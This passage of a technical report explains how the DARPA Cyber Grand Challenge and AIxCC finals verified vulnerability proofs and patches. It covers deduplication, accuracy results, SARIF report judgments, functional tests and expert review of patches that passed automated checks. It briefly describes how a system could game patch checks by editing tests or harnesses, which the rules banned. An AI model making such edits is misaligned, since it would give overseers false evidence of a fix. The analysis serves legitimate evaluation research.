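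seed = H(team 1) ⊕ H(team 2) ⊕ … ⊕ H(team 7) ⊕ H(DARPA)

Each H is a hash of a team's name and phrase, and ⊕ compares two numbers bit by bit, giving 1 where they differ and 0 where they match. A week before the teams' deadline, DARPA published a hash that committed it to its own phrase, so it couldn't change the phrase after seeing the others. No team could calculate the seed without DARPA's phrase, which DARPA promised to reveal after the event so that anyone could check the calculation.

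In 2025 the difficulty came from memory left over from earlier runs. To save time, a fuzzing engine runs a harness many times without restarting it, so one run can affect the next. The systemd flaw that caused a crash only on the second run was a double free. The first run probably left behind a reference to memory it had already freed, and the second run then freed that memory again.

The systems that ran the input only once had a reason to discard it, since submitting a PoV that didn't reproduce would lower their accuracy score. But their test was stricter than the referee's, which allowed 100 runs. Zhang and colleagues found that an ordinary fuzzer could discover this flaw under laboratory conditions, so the systems that discarded the input lost a proof they could have obtained.

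Other proofs were never tested. Wireshark's build produced 47 harnesses of about 455 megabytes each, more than 20 gigabytes in total, and some systems ran out of disk space or memory. The tasks based on PDFBox, a Java library for reading PDF files, downloaded their own copy of Jazzer and bypassed the tools the systems had installed. According to Zhang and colleagues, practical failures like these caused most of the cases in which competing systems missed something an ordinary fuzzer could find.

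DARPA's scoring system could also make mistakes. In a practice event before the 2015 qualifier, it recorded a valid PoV, written by the program's own author, as having failed against the original binary. Several replacement binaries then received security scores that were too high because they appeared to withstand the attack. The FuzzBomb team reported the problem, and DARPA published corrected scores.

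### Deciding how many vulnerabilities there are

Once a referee has accepted two crashing inputs, it still has to decide whether they demonstrate one flaw or two. A name of 17 letters and a name of 40 letters both crash the parser because the same comparison is missing. A system could submit thousands of such names, which DARPA called "PoV stuffing" when it planned the qualifier. DARPA saw no easy way to distinguish this from finding many different flaws, which is much harder, and it considered what makes a flaw unique a matter of judgment. Its scoring staff also couldn't settle the matter by repairing the programs themselves, because they could see which team had sent each submission. DARPA avoided the problem by giving credit for only one PoV per program.

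In the 2025 final, one project could contain several flaws and a system could earn points for each, so DARPA had to identify duplicate PoVs. It treated two PoVs as duplicates if they triggered the same underlying vulnerability. It combined several methods to decide this, including a comparison of the crashes and a comparison based on patches the organisers had designed.

Comparing crashes is quick. A crash report includes a *stack trace*, which lists the functions that were running when the program stopped, and two reports with the same trace probably have the same cause. A trace is available even for a flaw nobody planted. But one flaw can produce different traces. Without a sanitizer, a short overflow and a long one may corrupt different data and make the program fail in different places. Two separate flaws in the same function can also produce nearly identical traces.

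The other method uses repairs. Let P be the original program and Pᵢ the same program with only flaw i fixed. An input x belongs to flaw i if

bad(P, x) and ¬bad(Pᵢ, x)

An input triggers flaw i if it crashes the original program but no longer does so once flaw i is fixed. Restoring the parser's length check stops the crashes from both the 17-letter and the 40-letter name, so both names trigger the same flaw. To allow this kind of comparison, the 2016 organisers required authors to give each planted flaw a numbered patch that could be switched on separately.

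This method requires a good patch for each flaw, so it can't be used at first for flaws that the organisers didn't know about. It can also be inconclusive when an input would trigger two flaws, one after the other. Fixing only the first may let the program run on to the second crash, so the input seems to belong to neither flaw.

The competing systems had no access to the organisers' patches. They grouped their own crashes by stack trace, type of error or similarity between inputs, and the systems from Theori and FuzzingBrain also asked language models which PoVs were equivalent. The organisers had planted five flaws in shadowsocks-libev, a network proxy, all in one large function that parses JSON, a common text format for data. Zhang and colleagues describe them as the same mistake repeated in five places. AddressSanitizer labels all five "heap-buffer-overflow", its label for both reads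 and writes beyond the end of a block of memory, and the crash reports differed only in their line numbers.

Systems that grouped crashes by function therefore treated the five flaws as one and could hold back valid proofs of the other four. Grouping by line number would have separated them, but it would also have split some single flaws into several. Splitting was the safer mistake in this contest, because merging two real flaws could lose a team all the points for one of them. A reproducible duplicate did not count against a team's accuracy. It could still lower the team's score somewhat, because DARPA scored only the last PoV a team submitted for each flaw and later submissions earned less.

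Crashes caused by a time limit are harder still to sort. The stack trace shows only where the program was when time ran out, which may vary from run to run and may be far from the faulty loop. One PDFBox harness could reach four planted flaws that made the program run too long and two that exhausted its memory. The easiest flaw to trigger hid others, because a fuzzer kept hitting it and rarely got further. A system could have patched that flaw in its own copy and continued the search, but Zhang and colleagues report that no system tried.

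## False, duplicate and trivial vulnerability reports

A vulnerability report can waste a maintainer's time in four ways. The input may not crash the program when someone else runs it. The crash may duplicate one the maintainer already knows about, or it may be real and new but hardly matter. A report without an input may be wrong. Rerunning inputs can filter out crashes that don't reproduce and most duplicates. It doesn't show how much a crash matters, and it isn't possible when a report has no input.

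### Proofs that did not reproduce

In the 2025 final, 38 of the 241 PoVs that counted towards the teams' accuracy were wrong. The table uses the counts and percentages that Zhang and colleagues give for each team, and the number of rejections is calculated from these.

| Team | Counted PoVs | Rejected | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 43 | 0 | 100% |
| Lacrosse | 1 | 0 | 100% |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | 45 | 4 | 91.1% |
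| Trail of Bits | 31 | 3 | 90.3% |
| Shellphish | 31 | 3 | 90.3% |
| FuzzingBrain | 35 | 7 | 80.0% |
| Theori | 55 | 21 | 61.8% |

Theori's system produced more than half of the rejected PoVs. It also produced 34 valid ones, more than any team except Team Atlanta and 42-b3yond-6ug. Zhang and colleagues attribute the low figures for Theori and FuzzingBrain mostly to bursts of invalid submissions on a few tasks.

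These rejections show that the check worked. The 38 claims earned no points, and DARPA also lowered a team's score for inaccuracy. Nobody had to study the code to learn which claims were unfounded. If a maintainer had received Theori's 55 claims as written descriptions, they would have had to investigate each one, and 21 of those investigations would have found nothing.

DARPA used a narrow measure of accuracy, counting a PoV as inaccurate if its crash did not reproduce. Repeat reports of a known flaw did not affect a team's accuracy, and neither did reproducible crashes caused by an error in the harness. A rejected PoV doesn't prove that the code is sound, because the system may have correctly identified a flaw but failed to build an input that triggers it reliably.

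Trail of Bits' *AIxCC finals* (2025), published shortly before DARPA announced the results, lists how aggressively to submit as one of the questions that the finalists approached differently. But Zhang and colleagues found that all seven systems submitted each new PoV immediately. Any difference in caution must therefore have been in how thoroughly a system tested an input before treating it as a PoV.

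A proof can also succeed in its author's tests but fail in the referee's. This happened in 2016 with the decoy flaw that one team added to its patches. Price and colleagues describe it as a simple buffer overflow that was easy to find and exploit. Whether the program could reach the overflow depended on cpuid, an instruction that reports the type of processor. Common analysis tools handled cpuid differently from the contest's hardware. Several rivals built attacks on the flaw, but none could succeed in the contest. If the referee had accepted the rivals' own test records, it would have credited them with successful attacks.

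### A lucky guess

In the 2016 final, the referee also made the opposite mistake and accepted a proof that revealed nothing about the program. One team's machine sent a generic PoV whenever it had no working attack on a service. This PoV submitted four random bytes as the contents of the secret page, and according to Price and colleagues, the guess was correct once.

With 4,093 runs of four bytes on the 4,096-byte page, one random guess had a chance of about

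p = 4,093 / 2³² ≈ 1 / 1,049,000

A team could launch up to ten attacks per round on each rival's copy of each service, and failed attacks cost it nothing. With six rivals, that allowed 60 guesses per program per round. If all 82 programs had been in play for all 96 rounds, a team that did nothing but guess would have had 82 × 96 × 60 = 472,320 attempts. Its chance of at least one success would have been

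1 − (1 − p)^472,320 ≈ 36%

The real chance was lower, because the organisers brought programs in and out of play and the team guessed only when it had nothing better. With an average of 15 programs in play, for instance, constant guessing would have given 86,400 attempts and a chance of about 8%. The strategy may well have hurt the team more than it helped, since at least twice the machine replaced a working attack with a random guess that failed.

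Requiring two correct answers in a row would have cut the odds of guessing correctly to about one in 1.1 trillion, close to the odds of guessing the register values in a Type 1 proof. It would also have penalised genuine attacks that worked only some of the time, which included about 30% of the exploits Shellphish's machine generated.

A crash triggered by luck is still valid evidence, because the crash itself is what's being reported. The four secret bytes were only indirect evidence of a leak, because someone could guess them without having read them.

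### Twelve hundred reports of one flaw

Lacrosse's perfect accuracy is based on a single counted PoV, although its system produced more than 1,200 for the same planted flaw. Zhang and colleagues record that Lacrosse removed duplicates by comparing hashes of the inputs. A hash changes completely if one letter of the input changes, so this method removes only exact copies. A system that used it on the example parser would count forty As and forty Bs as two discoveries. The other six systems all examined the crashes in some way, which would have grouped the two inputs together. Lacrosse's use of hashes probably explains much of its duplication.

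DARPA could be lenient about repeats because its scoring system sorted them automatically and could use each variant PoV as another input for testing a patch.

A maintainer without such a system would have to open the reports one by one to learn that they were about the same line of code, and could easily miss any other flaw reported that week. The accuracy figure doesn't measure this extra work, which matters to projects already struggling with large numbers of AI-written reports.

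### Judging reports that came without an input

The SARIF task tested whether a system could recognise a false report without being given a crashing input. Each of the 13 reports gave the suspected flaw's type and location in the code. Eight were valid, and the five invalid ones concerned libexif, Wireshark and the data-transfer tool curl. DARPA told teams to judge only the described flaw at the described location. For example, teams were supposed to mark a report "incorrect" if it alleged an overflow in a function that had a different defect instead.

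Team Atlanta, Trail of Bits and FuzzingBrain used mainly their own PoVs to judge reports. When one of their crashes matched the location in a report, they called the report correct. When none did, Team Atlanta and Trail of Bits sent no verdict. In those cases, FuzzingBrain used a language model to judge the report, but submitted the verdict only if it was "correct".

Shellphish and 42-b3yond-6ug let a language model examine the code and judge each report correct or incorrect. If the model was unsure, 42-b3yond-6ug fell back on its PoVs. Theori compared each report with its system's list of suspected flaws. It called the report incorrect if it found no match, but changed the verdict if evidence turned up later. Lacrosse also built a language-model judge but had no counted verdicts.

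| Team | Main evidence | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Trail of Bits | A matching PoV | 1 of 1 |
| FuzzingBrain | A matching PoV | 7 of 7 |
| Team Atlanta | A matching PoV | 6 of 8 |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | A language model's judgement | 10 of 13 |
| Shellphish | A language model's judgement | 9 of 13 |
| Theori | A list of suspected flaws | 5 of 8 |

These figures come from Zhang and colleagues, who give FuzzingBrain's accuracy as 100% in one place and 87.5% in another. The lower figure probably includes a verdict that the system later replaced, since DARPA counted replaced verdicts as wrong. Theori's eight may also include a replaced verdict.

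The three teams that relied on PoVs were right in 14 of 16 verdicts, compared with 19 of 26 for the two that relied on a language model's judgement. But the PoV teams never called a report incorrect, so they identified none of the five invalid ones. The lack of a crashing input may only mean that the search failed, so anyone dismissing a report has to reason about the code.

The language models did not judge the reports especially well. A system that called all 13 reports correct without reading them would have been right eight times, and the two systems were right nine and ten times. With so few reports, chance could account for the difference. The two systems still earned the most points for this task by answering everything, with 42-b3yond-6ug first and Shellphish second. Trail of Bits gave one careful verdict and earned one point.

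Team Atlanta's two mistakes are more surprising, because in both cases its system matched a false report to a working PoV, so a real crash supported the verdict. Suppose a report alleges that the example parser frees its buffer twice, and a system already has the forty As, which crash the program inside the same function. If the system compares only locations, it will endorse the report, even though the parser correctly frees the buffer once and the crash comes from the overflow. A maintainer who trusted the explanation would search for a second call to free, find none, and perhaps close the report with the overflow still in place.

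This kind of confusion could arise in the contest's libexif task, which came with an invalid report but also contained a real planted flaw. A system that found the real flaw had a crash in the same project as the false description. DARPA could tell the two apart more easily because it had withheld crashing inputs for the valid reports and could check whether a team's PoV triggered the same flaw as its own. The competing systems had only the text of the report and the code.

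### Real crashes that may not matter

Zhang and colleagues report that the systems also found 25 flaws that nobody had planted, spread across ten of the projects. More than half were in two Java libraries, PDFBox and POI (which reads Microsoft Office documents). A valid PoV scored the same whatever kind of crash it caused, and most of these crashes were less severe than the parser's overflow.

At least five are cases of memory exhaustion. For example, a file might specify an enormous table, and the library sets aside memory for it before checking whether the table is there. The tester chooses the memory limit, so the same file might only cause a delay on a computer with more memory.

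At least five more are stack overflows in Java code. A function that reads nested structures often calls itself once for each level, and each call uses part of a limited area of memory called the stack. A document with many thousands of levels uses up the stack, and Java raises an error, which the surrounding application can catch. Unlike the buffer overflow in the parser, this doesn't change neighbouring memory, and the attacker gains no control over the program.

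Four of the ten flaws in C projects are signed integer overflows, three of them in shadowsocks-libev. UndefinedBehaviorSanitizer stops the program as soon as a calculation goes out of range. In an ordinary build, the number often wraps round, so that a very large positive value becomes negative, and the program carries on. This can be harmless, or it can lead to a serious attack if the program then uses the wrong number as a buffer size. The sanitizer's report doesn't show which, because the run ends before the program uses the number.

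Only two of the C entries are buffer overflows like the parser's, one in curl and one in Wireshark. The other four are a memory leak, a segmentation fault and two cases where the program stopped itself with an abort signal.

None of this makes the findings false. A PDF that exhausts memory might close one window on a home computer, but it could interrupt the service for everyone on a company's server that converts files uploaded by strangers. The code and the crashing input are the same in both cases, so only someone who knows how people use the library can tell which case applies.

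A crash also does not show that an attacker can reach the faulty code. A harness skips everything the program would normally do before running the function under test. Suppose the real program's network code discards any message longer than 17 bytes before it reaches the example parser. The forty As would still crash the harness, and the fault would still be in the parser, so the PoV would satisfy DARPA's rules. But no message from the network could cause the overflow. The maintainers might want to fix the fault anyway, because another program could use the same parser without that protection, but they could reasonably fix other things first.

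Some of the flaws the organisers planted were in code written only for the contest. daniel.haxx.se's *AIxCC curl details* (2025) reports that for one of the five curl tasks, the organisers added a handler for a new protocol to curl. Finding a crash there was a fair test of a CRS, but the crash would not have affected anyone running the real curl.

A stricter definition of proof would exclude many of the milder crashes. In 2016, exhausting a program's memory would have earned nothing, because a PoV had to control two registers or read the secret page. But the stricter rule also meant that fewer flaws counted. Price and colleagues report that the competitors proved only 20 of the final's 82 programs vulnerable, although every program contained at least one planted flaw. Patches and the difficulty of working without source code also contributed to that low number.

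### Flaws that do not crash

For the 2025 final, DARPA defined a vulnerability as a flaw that enables a crash reachable through a harness. Many serious flaws never cause a crash. For example, a customer on a shop's website might view an invoice at an address ending in 1001, change the number to 1002 and see a stranger's invoice. The server works as its programmers intended, but they forgot to check who was requesting the invoice. A sanitizer for memory errors would not detect this flaw, because the program makes no memory errors.

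Cryptographic mistakes can be just as hard to notice. If a program derived its secret keys from the time of day, its messages would still encrypt and decrypt correctly, and every functional test would pass. But an attacker who knew roughly when the program made a key could try all the likely times and read the messages.

Neither flaw could have scored in the final unless the organisers had arranged for it to cause a crash. The same limit applied to the SARIF task, for which DARPA stated that all valid reports would describe crashes that a harness could reach and a sanitizer would trigger. The results are therefore little evidence of how well the systems could find errors in access control or cryptography.

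Requiring a crashing input can also hide a flaw that does cause a crash. Two of the planted curl flaws were null-pointer dereferences behind layers of encoding. To reach one, an input had to get through a series of operations on its individual bits. The other required data encrypted with AES, a standard cipher, and then converted to text. Zhang and colleagues report that neither the competing systems nor their own fuzzer triggered either flaw, and they suggest that language models made errors that accumulated over the steps. A system might have found the faulty line by reading the code but still had no PoV to submit.

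Other kinds of proof could work in some of these cases. In 2016, the secret page let a referee confirm a leak without a crash. A tester could adapt the idea to the shop by putting a long random code in one customer's invoice and giving the system under test a different customer's account. The code would be too long to guess, so if the system reported it, the system must have read an invoice it had no right to see or found the code somewhere else the code should not have been. But the tester would first have to decide who may see what, and for a large application that can mean writing down rules that exist only in the developers' heads.

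Some weaknesses take too much computation to demonstrate. For example, a program might encrypt medical records with a key so short that a large computing cluster could find it in a year, which is longer than a contest can wait. An expert could confirm the weakness by reading the line of code that sets the key's length, but a referee that accepts only crashes as proof would have to reject the report.

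## How a patch is checked

A referee checks a patch by running the repaired program on ordinary inputs, which it should handle as before, and on attacks, which should no longer work. Consider three possible patches for the example parser. The *bounds check*, which is the correct repair, rejects any message whose length byte exceeds 16. The *blanket refusal* rejects every message. The *length-40 filter* rejects only messages whose length byte is exactly 40. All three stop the forty As, so the referee needs other inputs to tell them apart.

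### Test generators

In the Cyber Grand Challenge, each author's test generator could produce thousands of functional tests, along with the logic for judging the replies. For the final, DARPA required every generator to be able to produce at least a million different tests, and it banned handwritten tests. A generator for the parser might pick a length from 0 to 16, make up a name of that length, send both, and check that the program returned the same name.

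Authors could not build tests by running the program and recording its replies. A recording would include any wrong replies the program gave, and it would be useless for replies that depended on the secret page, whose contents changed with every connection. The generator had to work out the right answers separately, although it could use the same algorithms as the program. The test software received a copy of the secret page, so it could also check replies that depended on it.

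The tests had to cover every major function of a program. DARPA warned authors that code no test exercised might count as superfluous. For example, if the parser also accepted an optional nickname but no test included one, a patch that deleted the nickname code would still pass every test.

Competitors could see the tests in their network traffic during the final, but memorising them would have helped little because the generator could keep producing new ones. Authors could also delay the tests of some features until later rounds, so a replacement binary with a disabled feature might score well at first and then begin to fail.

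The organisers also checked the tests. They ran the functional tests on both the vulnerable program and the author's patched version, and confirmed that the author's PoVs worked before the patch and failed after it. This showed that at least one good repair could pass.

A replacement binary's functionality score fell faster than the share of tests it passed, so a binary that failed a tenth of the tests lost more than a tenth of the score. A binary that refused every input would fail nearly all the tests, though it might pass one that sent a malformed message and expected a rejection.

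### Limits on memory, time and file size

A replacement binary can give every right answer and still be too slow to use. DARPA's *Scoring a Challenge Binary Set*, written to help teams estimate their own results, gives approximate formulas for the extra cost, or overhead, of a replacement:

time overhead = (processor time of replacement ÷ processor time of reference) − 1

memory overhead = ½ × (ratio of peak memory + ratio of page faults) − 1

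file-size overhead = (size of replacement ÷ size of reference) − 1

A page fault is counted when a program uses a page of memory that the operating system hasn't yet set up for it. Teams could add up the measurements from all the tests before dividing. The official measurements used the author's own patched version as the reference, so a cyber reasoning system (CRS) did not lose points for overhead that the author's repair also had.

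The performance score depended on the largest of the overheads in processor time, memory and file size, with the file size overhead counted at a quarter of its value. If a replacement used 8% more processor time and 12% more memory, and its file was 36% larger, the file size counted as 9% and the overhead was therefore 12%. The referee then took the lower of the performance and functionality scores, so a good score on one could not make up for a poor score on the other.

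In the qualifier, an overhead of up to 10% carried no penalty. Beyond that the score fell steeply, reaching zero at 100%, when a patched program needed twice the time or memory of the original. For the final, Price and colleagues lowered the allowance to 5% to match what industry expected of a security product, citing the rules of a Microsoft contest. The allowance for growth in file size fell from 40% to 20%. The final also counted elapsed time, because teams could place filters in front of a program, which might delay its traffic.

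These limits were meant to favour repairs of particular flaws over general hardening. A CRS could partly protect the parser without analysing it, by adding a safety check before every jump in the program. Those checks would take time and memory, whereas the bounds check adds a single comparison.

This didn't work as planned because the contest's programs were so small. Some used so few pages of memory that one extra page might have reduced the availability score to zero. To make room, the organisers embedded a PDF in each program, along with code that calculated its checksum, neither of which the program needed to do its job. Teams could discover this in the testing phase, delete both, and use the freed resources for general defences. Many replacement binaries used less memory and processor time than the originals. Price and colleagues concluded that such limits alone cannot force teams to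 make targeted repairs to small programs.

DARPA set no comparable limits for the 2025 final, so a patch that made the parser pause for a second on every message could have received a full score if no test timed out. DARPA considered recognizing patches that barely affected performance, but this recognition would not have counted toward the score.

### Who supplies the attacks

In the qualifier, the referee ran the reference PoVs written by the program's author against each replacement binary. If the author had supplied only the forty As, the length-40 filter would have counted as a defence. The referee also ran the rivals' PoVs and gave a further bonus only to a replacement that stopped all of them. If even one rival's PoV had used a 17-letter name, the filter would have missed that bonus but still earned credit for stopping the author's attack.

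In the 2016 final, only rivals' attacks counted. While a patched service was offline, the other machines could download the replacement and compare it with the original. They would have found that the filter added one instruction, which compared the length with 40, and they could have sent a length of 41 instead.

This is a harder test than replaying old attacks, because the attacker can adapt to the patch. But it only works if a rival can attack the program. In 62 of the 82 programs, no machine proved a vulnerability, so a useless patch looked as secure as a correct one. Price and colleagues suggest that using reference PoVs in the final might have encouraged teams to deploy more defences and shown more clearly how well the machines could patch.

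### The 2025 final, step by step

DARPA's guide to the 2025 final describes a check with four main steps:

1. **Apply the patch.** The server makes the listed changes to the task's source code. If the task is based on a code change, the server applies that change first.
2. **Build the program.** The server compiles the patched source and the relevant harness.
3. **Run the functional tests.** These can include the project's own public tests and others that the organisers wrote for the task. A CRS might have no standard way to run them itself.
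4. **Replay the PoVs.** After the task's deadline, the organisers run every known input for the flaw, whichever team found it, along with their own. The patch must stop all of the resulting crashes.

The server tested each patch alone on the original code, so two patches from the same team could each pass and still conflict if a maintainer applied both.

Building the program was sometimes the slowest part of checking a patch. Zhang and colleagues found that Wireshark took more than seven minutes to build on a machine with 128 processor cores. Team Atlanta set its system a limit of 30 minutes to repair each flaw, and the Wireshark build used up much of that. In the laboratory, one of the team's patching agents could fix a Wireshark flaw that no system fixed in the final.

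During a task, a CRS could check the status of the evaluation on the server and revise a patch that had failed the functional tests. Such a failure didn't lower its accuracy, because DARPA reasoned that developers normally revise patches when automatic tests fail. Failing to apply or build did count against it. The PoVs were replayed after the deadline, so a CRS could revise a patch until it passed the tests but couldn't use the replay results to revise it further. In the semifinal, the server had reported only failures to apply or build.

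A patch could change only code in the project's target language, C or Java. The bans on editing tests and harnesses prevented two easy ways to pass the check with a bad patch. Without them, a CRS could have changed the "Alice" test to expect a rejection, and the blanket refusal would have passed. It could also have made the harness discard any message longer than 17 bytes. The forty As would then have had no effect in the contest, but the parser would have remained vulnerable everywhere else.

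For Java, DARPA also ruled out adding or changing a Security Manager, a component that can stop a program from opening files or starting other programs. Such a patch would block the harmful operation without correcting the code that attempted it. Patches that broke the rules on languages, tests or harnesses scored nothing and lowered the team's accuracy.

### Every known input for the same flaw

DARPA's guide illustrates the replay with an invented task. Four systems, A to D, submit seven PoVs, and the challenge authors (CA) supply three more. The organisers sort the ten inputs by the flaw they trigger:

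| Flaw | Inputs from the challenge authors | Inputs from the competing systems |
|---|---|---|
| Vuln-1 | CA-1 | A-1, B-1, B-2, D-1 |
| Vuln-2 | CA-2 | A-2 |
| Vuln-3 | CA-3 | D-2 |
| Vuln-4 | None | C-1 |

A patch for Vuln-2 must stop both A-2 and CA-2. A patch that stops only one has not fixed Vuln-2 and earns no credit. This applies to every team, including teams whose systems found neither input.

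In the semifinal, DARPA had scored each patch against an individual PoV, so the length-40 filter could pass a test that used only the forty As. DARPA's private test suite was a partial safeguard because it included other cases that reached known vulnerable code. Pooling the PoVs gave the referee more ways to expose a narrow patch. It also removed the semifinal's handicap on systems that were better at repairing vulnerabilities than at finding them.

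In the example, a patch for Vuln-1 has to stop five inputs, but a patch for Vuln-4 has to stop only one, which is a much easier test. Vuln-4 has no PoV from the challenge authors, so presumably nobody planted it. The replay is therefore likely to be weakest for newly discovered flaws, which matter most to a project's maintainers.

The variety of inputs matters more than their number. Strings of forty As, forty Bs and forty Cs are three different PoVs, but the length-40 filter blocks all three.

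The result also depends on how the organisers group the inputs. If they treated the 17-letter and 40-letter names as two flaws, the length-40 filter would count as a complete repair of one of them. If they grouped inputs for two different flaws together, a correct patch for either flaw would fail, because an input for the other would still crash the program.

Most of the competing systems ran their own version of the check before submitting a patch, though with different numbers of PoVs. According to Zhang and colleagues, the systems from Team Atlanta, Theori and 42-b3yond-6ug tested a patch on all the PoVs they had. Shellphish's used up to 20 per vulnerability, Trail of Bits' up to 15 per sanitizer, FuzzingBrain's up to five, and Lacrosse's one. Every system except 42-b3yond-6ug's also ran the project's own tests. None of them could test a patch on PoVs that only a rival had found.

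All the pooled inputs were attacks on the original program. In 2016, rivals could study a patched version and design an attack for it, but the 2025 rules gave them no opportunity to do so. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a future contest could bring this back by letting systems attack each other's patches.

### Choosing which patches count

One patch can fix several flaws, and a system may submit several overlapping patches for the same task, so the organisers had to decide which to credit. DARPA's guide gives priority to specific patches, then to the smallest set that fixes the most flaws, and then to the latest submission. The number of credited patches could not exceed the number of flaws fixed.

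Suppose the parser had a second overflow in the code that reads an email address, and a system submits one patch for the name, one for the address and one for both. If specificity comes first, the two separate patches count. Zhang and colleagues describe the procedure slightly differently, as a search for the smallest set of patches, with specificity deciding between those that cover the same flaw. A literal reading of that description would select the combined patch. In both accounts, the leftover patches counted as inaccurate.

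In the simplest case, where each patch fixed one flaw, the last submission for each flaw counted. A system could replace a poor patch with a better one, but the earlier patch still reduced its accuracy. This discouraged systems from submitting many guesses.

A broad patch was sometimes the sensible repair. Three systems fixed some of the five repeated overflows in shadowsocks-libev without a PoV for those flaws. Zhang and colleagues explain that some systems had recognised the pattern and corrected every instance together. The referee could use the pooled inputs to confirm repairs that the systems had been unable to test.

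### The three patches in the check

Suppose the functional tests for the parser send "Alice" and a 16-letter name. One team has submitted the forty As, and a rival has submitted a 17-letter name. Here are the results if the referee runs every step on every patch:

| Step | Bounds check | Blanket refusal | Length-40 filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apply and build | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Functional tests | Passes | **Fails** | Passes |
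| Replay of the forty As | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Replay of the 17-letter name | Passes | Passes | **Fails** |

Only the functional tests can catch the blanket refusal, because it stops every attack. The length-40 filter handles every ordinary message correctly, so only an attack with a length other than 40 can catch it. Without the rival's 17-letter name, the filter would pass the whole check and earn the same credit as the bounds check.

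A more believable mistake than the length-40 filter is to reject names longer than 17 letters instead of those longer than 16. That patch stops the forty As and accepts every legitimate name. It fails only on names of exactly 17 letters, which still write one byte beyond the buffer. Twenty PoVs with lengths from 20 to 200 would not reveal this mistake.

### What a long run of passes shows

Functional tests do allow a statistical statement about ordinary use. Let p be the probability that the patched program fails on one ordinary input chosen at random. If the inputs are independent, the probability of passing n tests in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect run, set this probability to 5%:

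(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

Passing all n tests gives 95% confidence that a program's true failure rate is below 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If the rate were higher, the program would have less than a 5% chance of passing every test.

In the 2016 final, a replacement program that passed all 1,050 functional tests in a round would probably fail on fewer than one in 350 ordinary inputs. DARPA planned to keep every program in play for at least ten rounds, and passing all 10,500 tests would lower that limit to one in 3,500. Passing a million tests without a failure would lower it to three in a million.

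The calculation assumes that the tests resemble real use. If some users of the parser send names with accented letters and the generator never produces any, the result doesn't apply to those users. The calculation also doesn't work for a typical open-source project's own tests, because developers choose those by hand. Passing 500 of them does not show that the failure rate is below 3 in 500, and running the same 500 again adds almost no information.

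Even with a perfect generator, the limit describes how often ordinary inputs cause a failure, but an attacker needs only one input that works and can send it every time. For example, if every test contains a name of 16 letters or fewer, the unpatched parser will also pass a million tests. Its failure rate on ordinary messages is below three in a million, but the forty As still crash it every time.

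Choosing test inputs from all possible messages, not just legitimate ones, would help find some flaws. If a tester picked the length byte at random from its 256 values and always sent a name of that length, 239 of the values would overflow the unpatched parser, so the tester would almost certainly find the flaw within a few attempts. The mistaken check for lengths above 17 fails on one value in 256, and ruling out a failure rate that high would take about 770 passing tests.

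Random tests trigger other flaws far too rarely to rule them out. For example, a program might misbehave only when a message contains one particular four-byte number in a certain place. There are about 4.3 billion such numbers, so a million random tests would have roughly a 1 in 4,300 chance of finding the right one. Ruling out the flaw with 95% confidence would take about 13 billion random tests without a failure, but an attacker who can read the number in the program's code could trigger it on the first attempt.

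The replayed PoVs do not fill this gap, because they came from deliberate searches and the calculation applies only to a random sample of attacks. Even if it did apply, a patch that stopped all five inputs for Vuln-1 could still fail against 45% of attacks.

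## Patches that broke software or left the flaw in place

A bad patch can stay in use because the system keeps it even though tests detect the damage, or because no test exercises what the patch broke. The clearest examples of machines ignoring or misreading their test results come from the 2016 final. The best evidence of damage that tests miss comes from people who read patches that had already passed.

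### Ignored and misread results in the 2016 final

During the final, the referee sent each machine data on how well its services were working, so a machine could detect harm from its own patches. Price and colleagues, drawing on interviews with the teams after the event, report that at least two teams still slowed their services badly by deploying flawed replacement binaries.

Team A's machine generally replaced a program only after a rival had broken into it. It then never replaced that program again, even if the referee reported that the new version had zero availability because it was too slow or no longer worked correctly. At the last minute, the team had removed the code for responding to poor availability. A working service earned points even in a round when a rival broke into it, but a service with zero availability earned nothing, so a patch that reduced availability to zero lost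 the team more points than the attack had.

Team B's machine replaced all but three of its programs, whether or not anyone had attacked them. If a replacement had poor availability, the machine put the original back. The rule was reasonable, but it also removed good patches, because all of a team's services ran on one computer. When one service used too much processor time, others slowed down too, and the referee reported poor availability for programs whose patches were fine. The machine then restored the flawed originals and did nothing about the service causing the slowdown.

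The referee had measured the slowdown correctly in these cases, but the measurement couldn't show which program caused it. Team B's machine always treated the program with the bad score as the cause. Testing each patch separately, as the server did in 2025, avoids this mistake. Team C's machine usually responded to poor availability by uploading a new replacement, which at least gave it a chance of keeping the repair.

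A patch can also introduce a new vulnerability. Price and colleagues found no evidence that anyone exploited a flaw that another team had introduced by accident, but the patches may still have contained such flaws. Some teams planted flaws in their patches on purpose, and the machines exploited few of these, so they could easily have missed accidental ones.

In 2025 a wrong patch that passed the functional tests was a more serious risk than one that failed them, because no running service depended on the patches and a CRS could revise a patch after it failed.

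### Reading patches that had passed

The most direct evidence on this risk comes from the laboratory experiment by Zhang and colleagues, in which experts rejected many patches that had passed automatic checks. The experiment compared Claude Code with MultiRetrieval, a small repair agent from Team Atlanta's system. MultiRetrieval searches the code and proposes changes without a separate step for diagnosing the flaw. Both agents used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025.

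The agents worked on all 63 flaws that the organisers had planted for the final. They received the organisers' crashing inputs and the sanitizer's reports, so they didn't have to find the flaws themselves. Each agent ran three times on every flaw. Claude Code could generate up to three patches for a flaw, while MultiRetrieval set its own number of attempts. Two reviewers independently judged the patches that passed the automatic checks. The review took two person-weeks for both agents.

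| | Claude Code | MultiRetrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws with a patch that passed the automatic checks | 53 of 63 (84%) | 57 of 63 (90%) |
| Flaws with a patch that the reviewers accepted | 33 of 63 (52%) | 31 of 63 (49%) |
| Flaws for which only wrong patches passed | 20 | 26 |

Zhang and colleagues describe the 20 and the 26 as numbers of patches, but the totals add up only if both figures are numbers of flaws, with the three runs combined. In that case, a flaw counted as repaired if any run produced a correct patch, even if another run produced a wrong patch that passed. The share of individual patches that were wrong may therefore have been higher than the reported 38% and 46%.

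MultiRetrieval was ahead by four flaws on the automatic checks but behind by two after the review. Neither gap is large enough to show which agent is better, but someone who chose by the automatic results would have picked the agent with more wrong patches.

In most of the successful repairs, the sanitizer's report pointed directly to the faulty code and the fix was a familiar one, such as adding a length check, adding a null-pointer check or removing an obvious backdoor. The agents did worse when the program crashed far from the original mistake or when the fix depended on code in other files.

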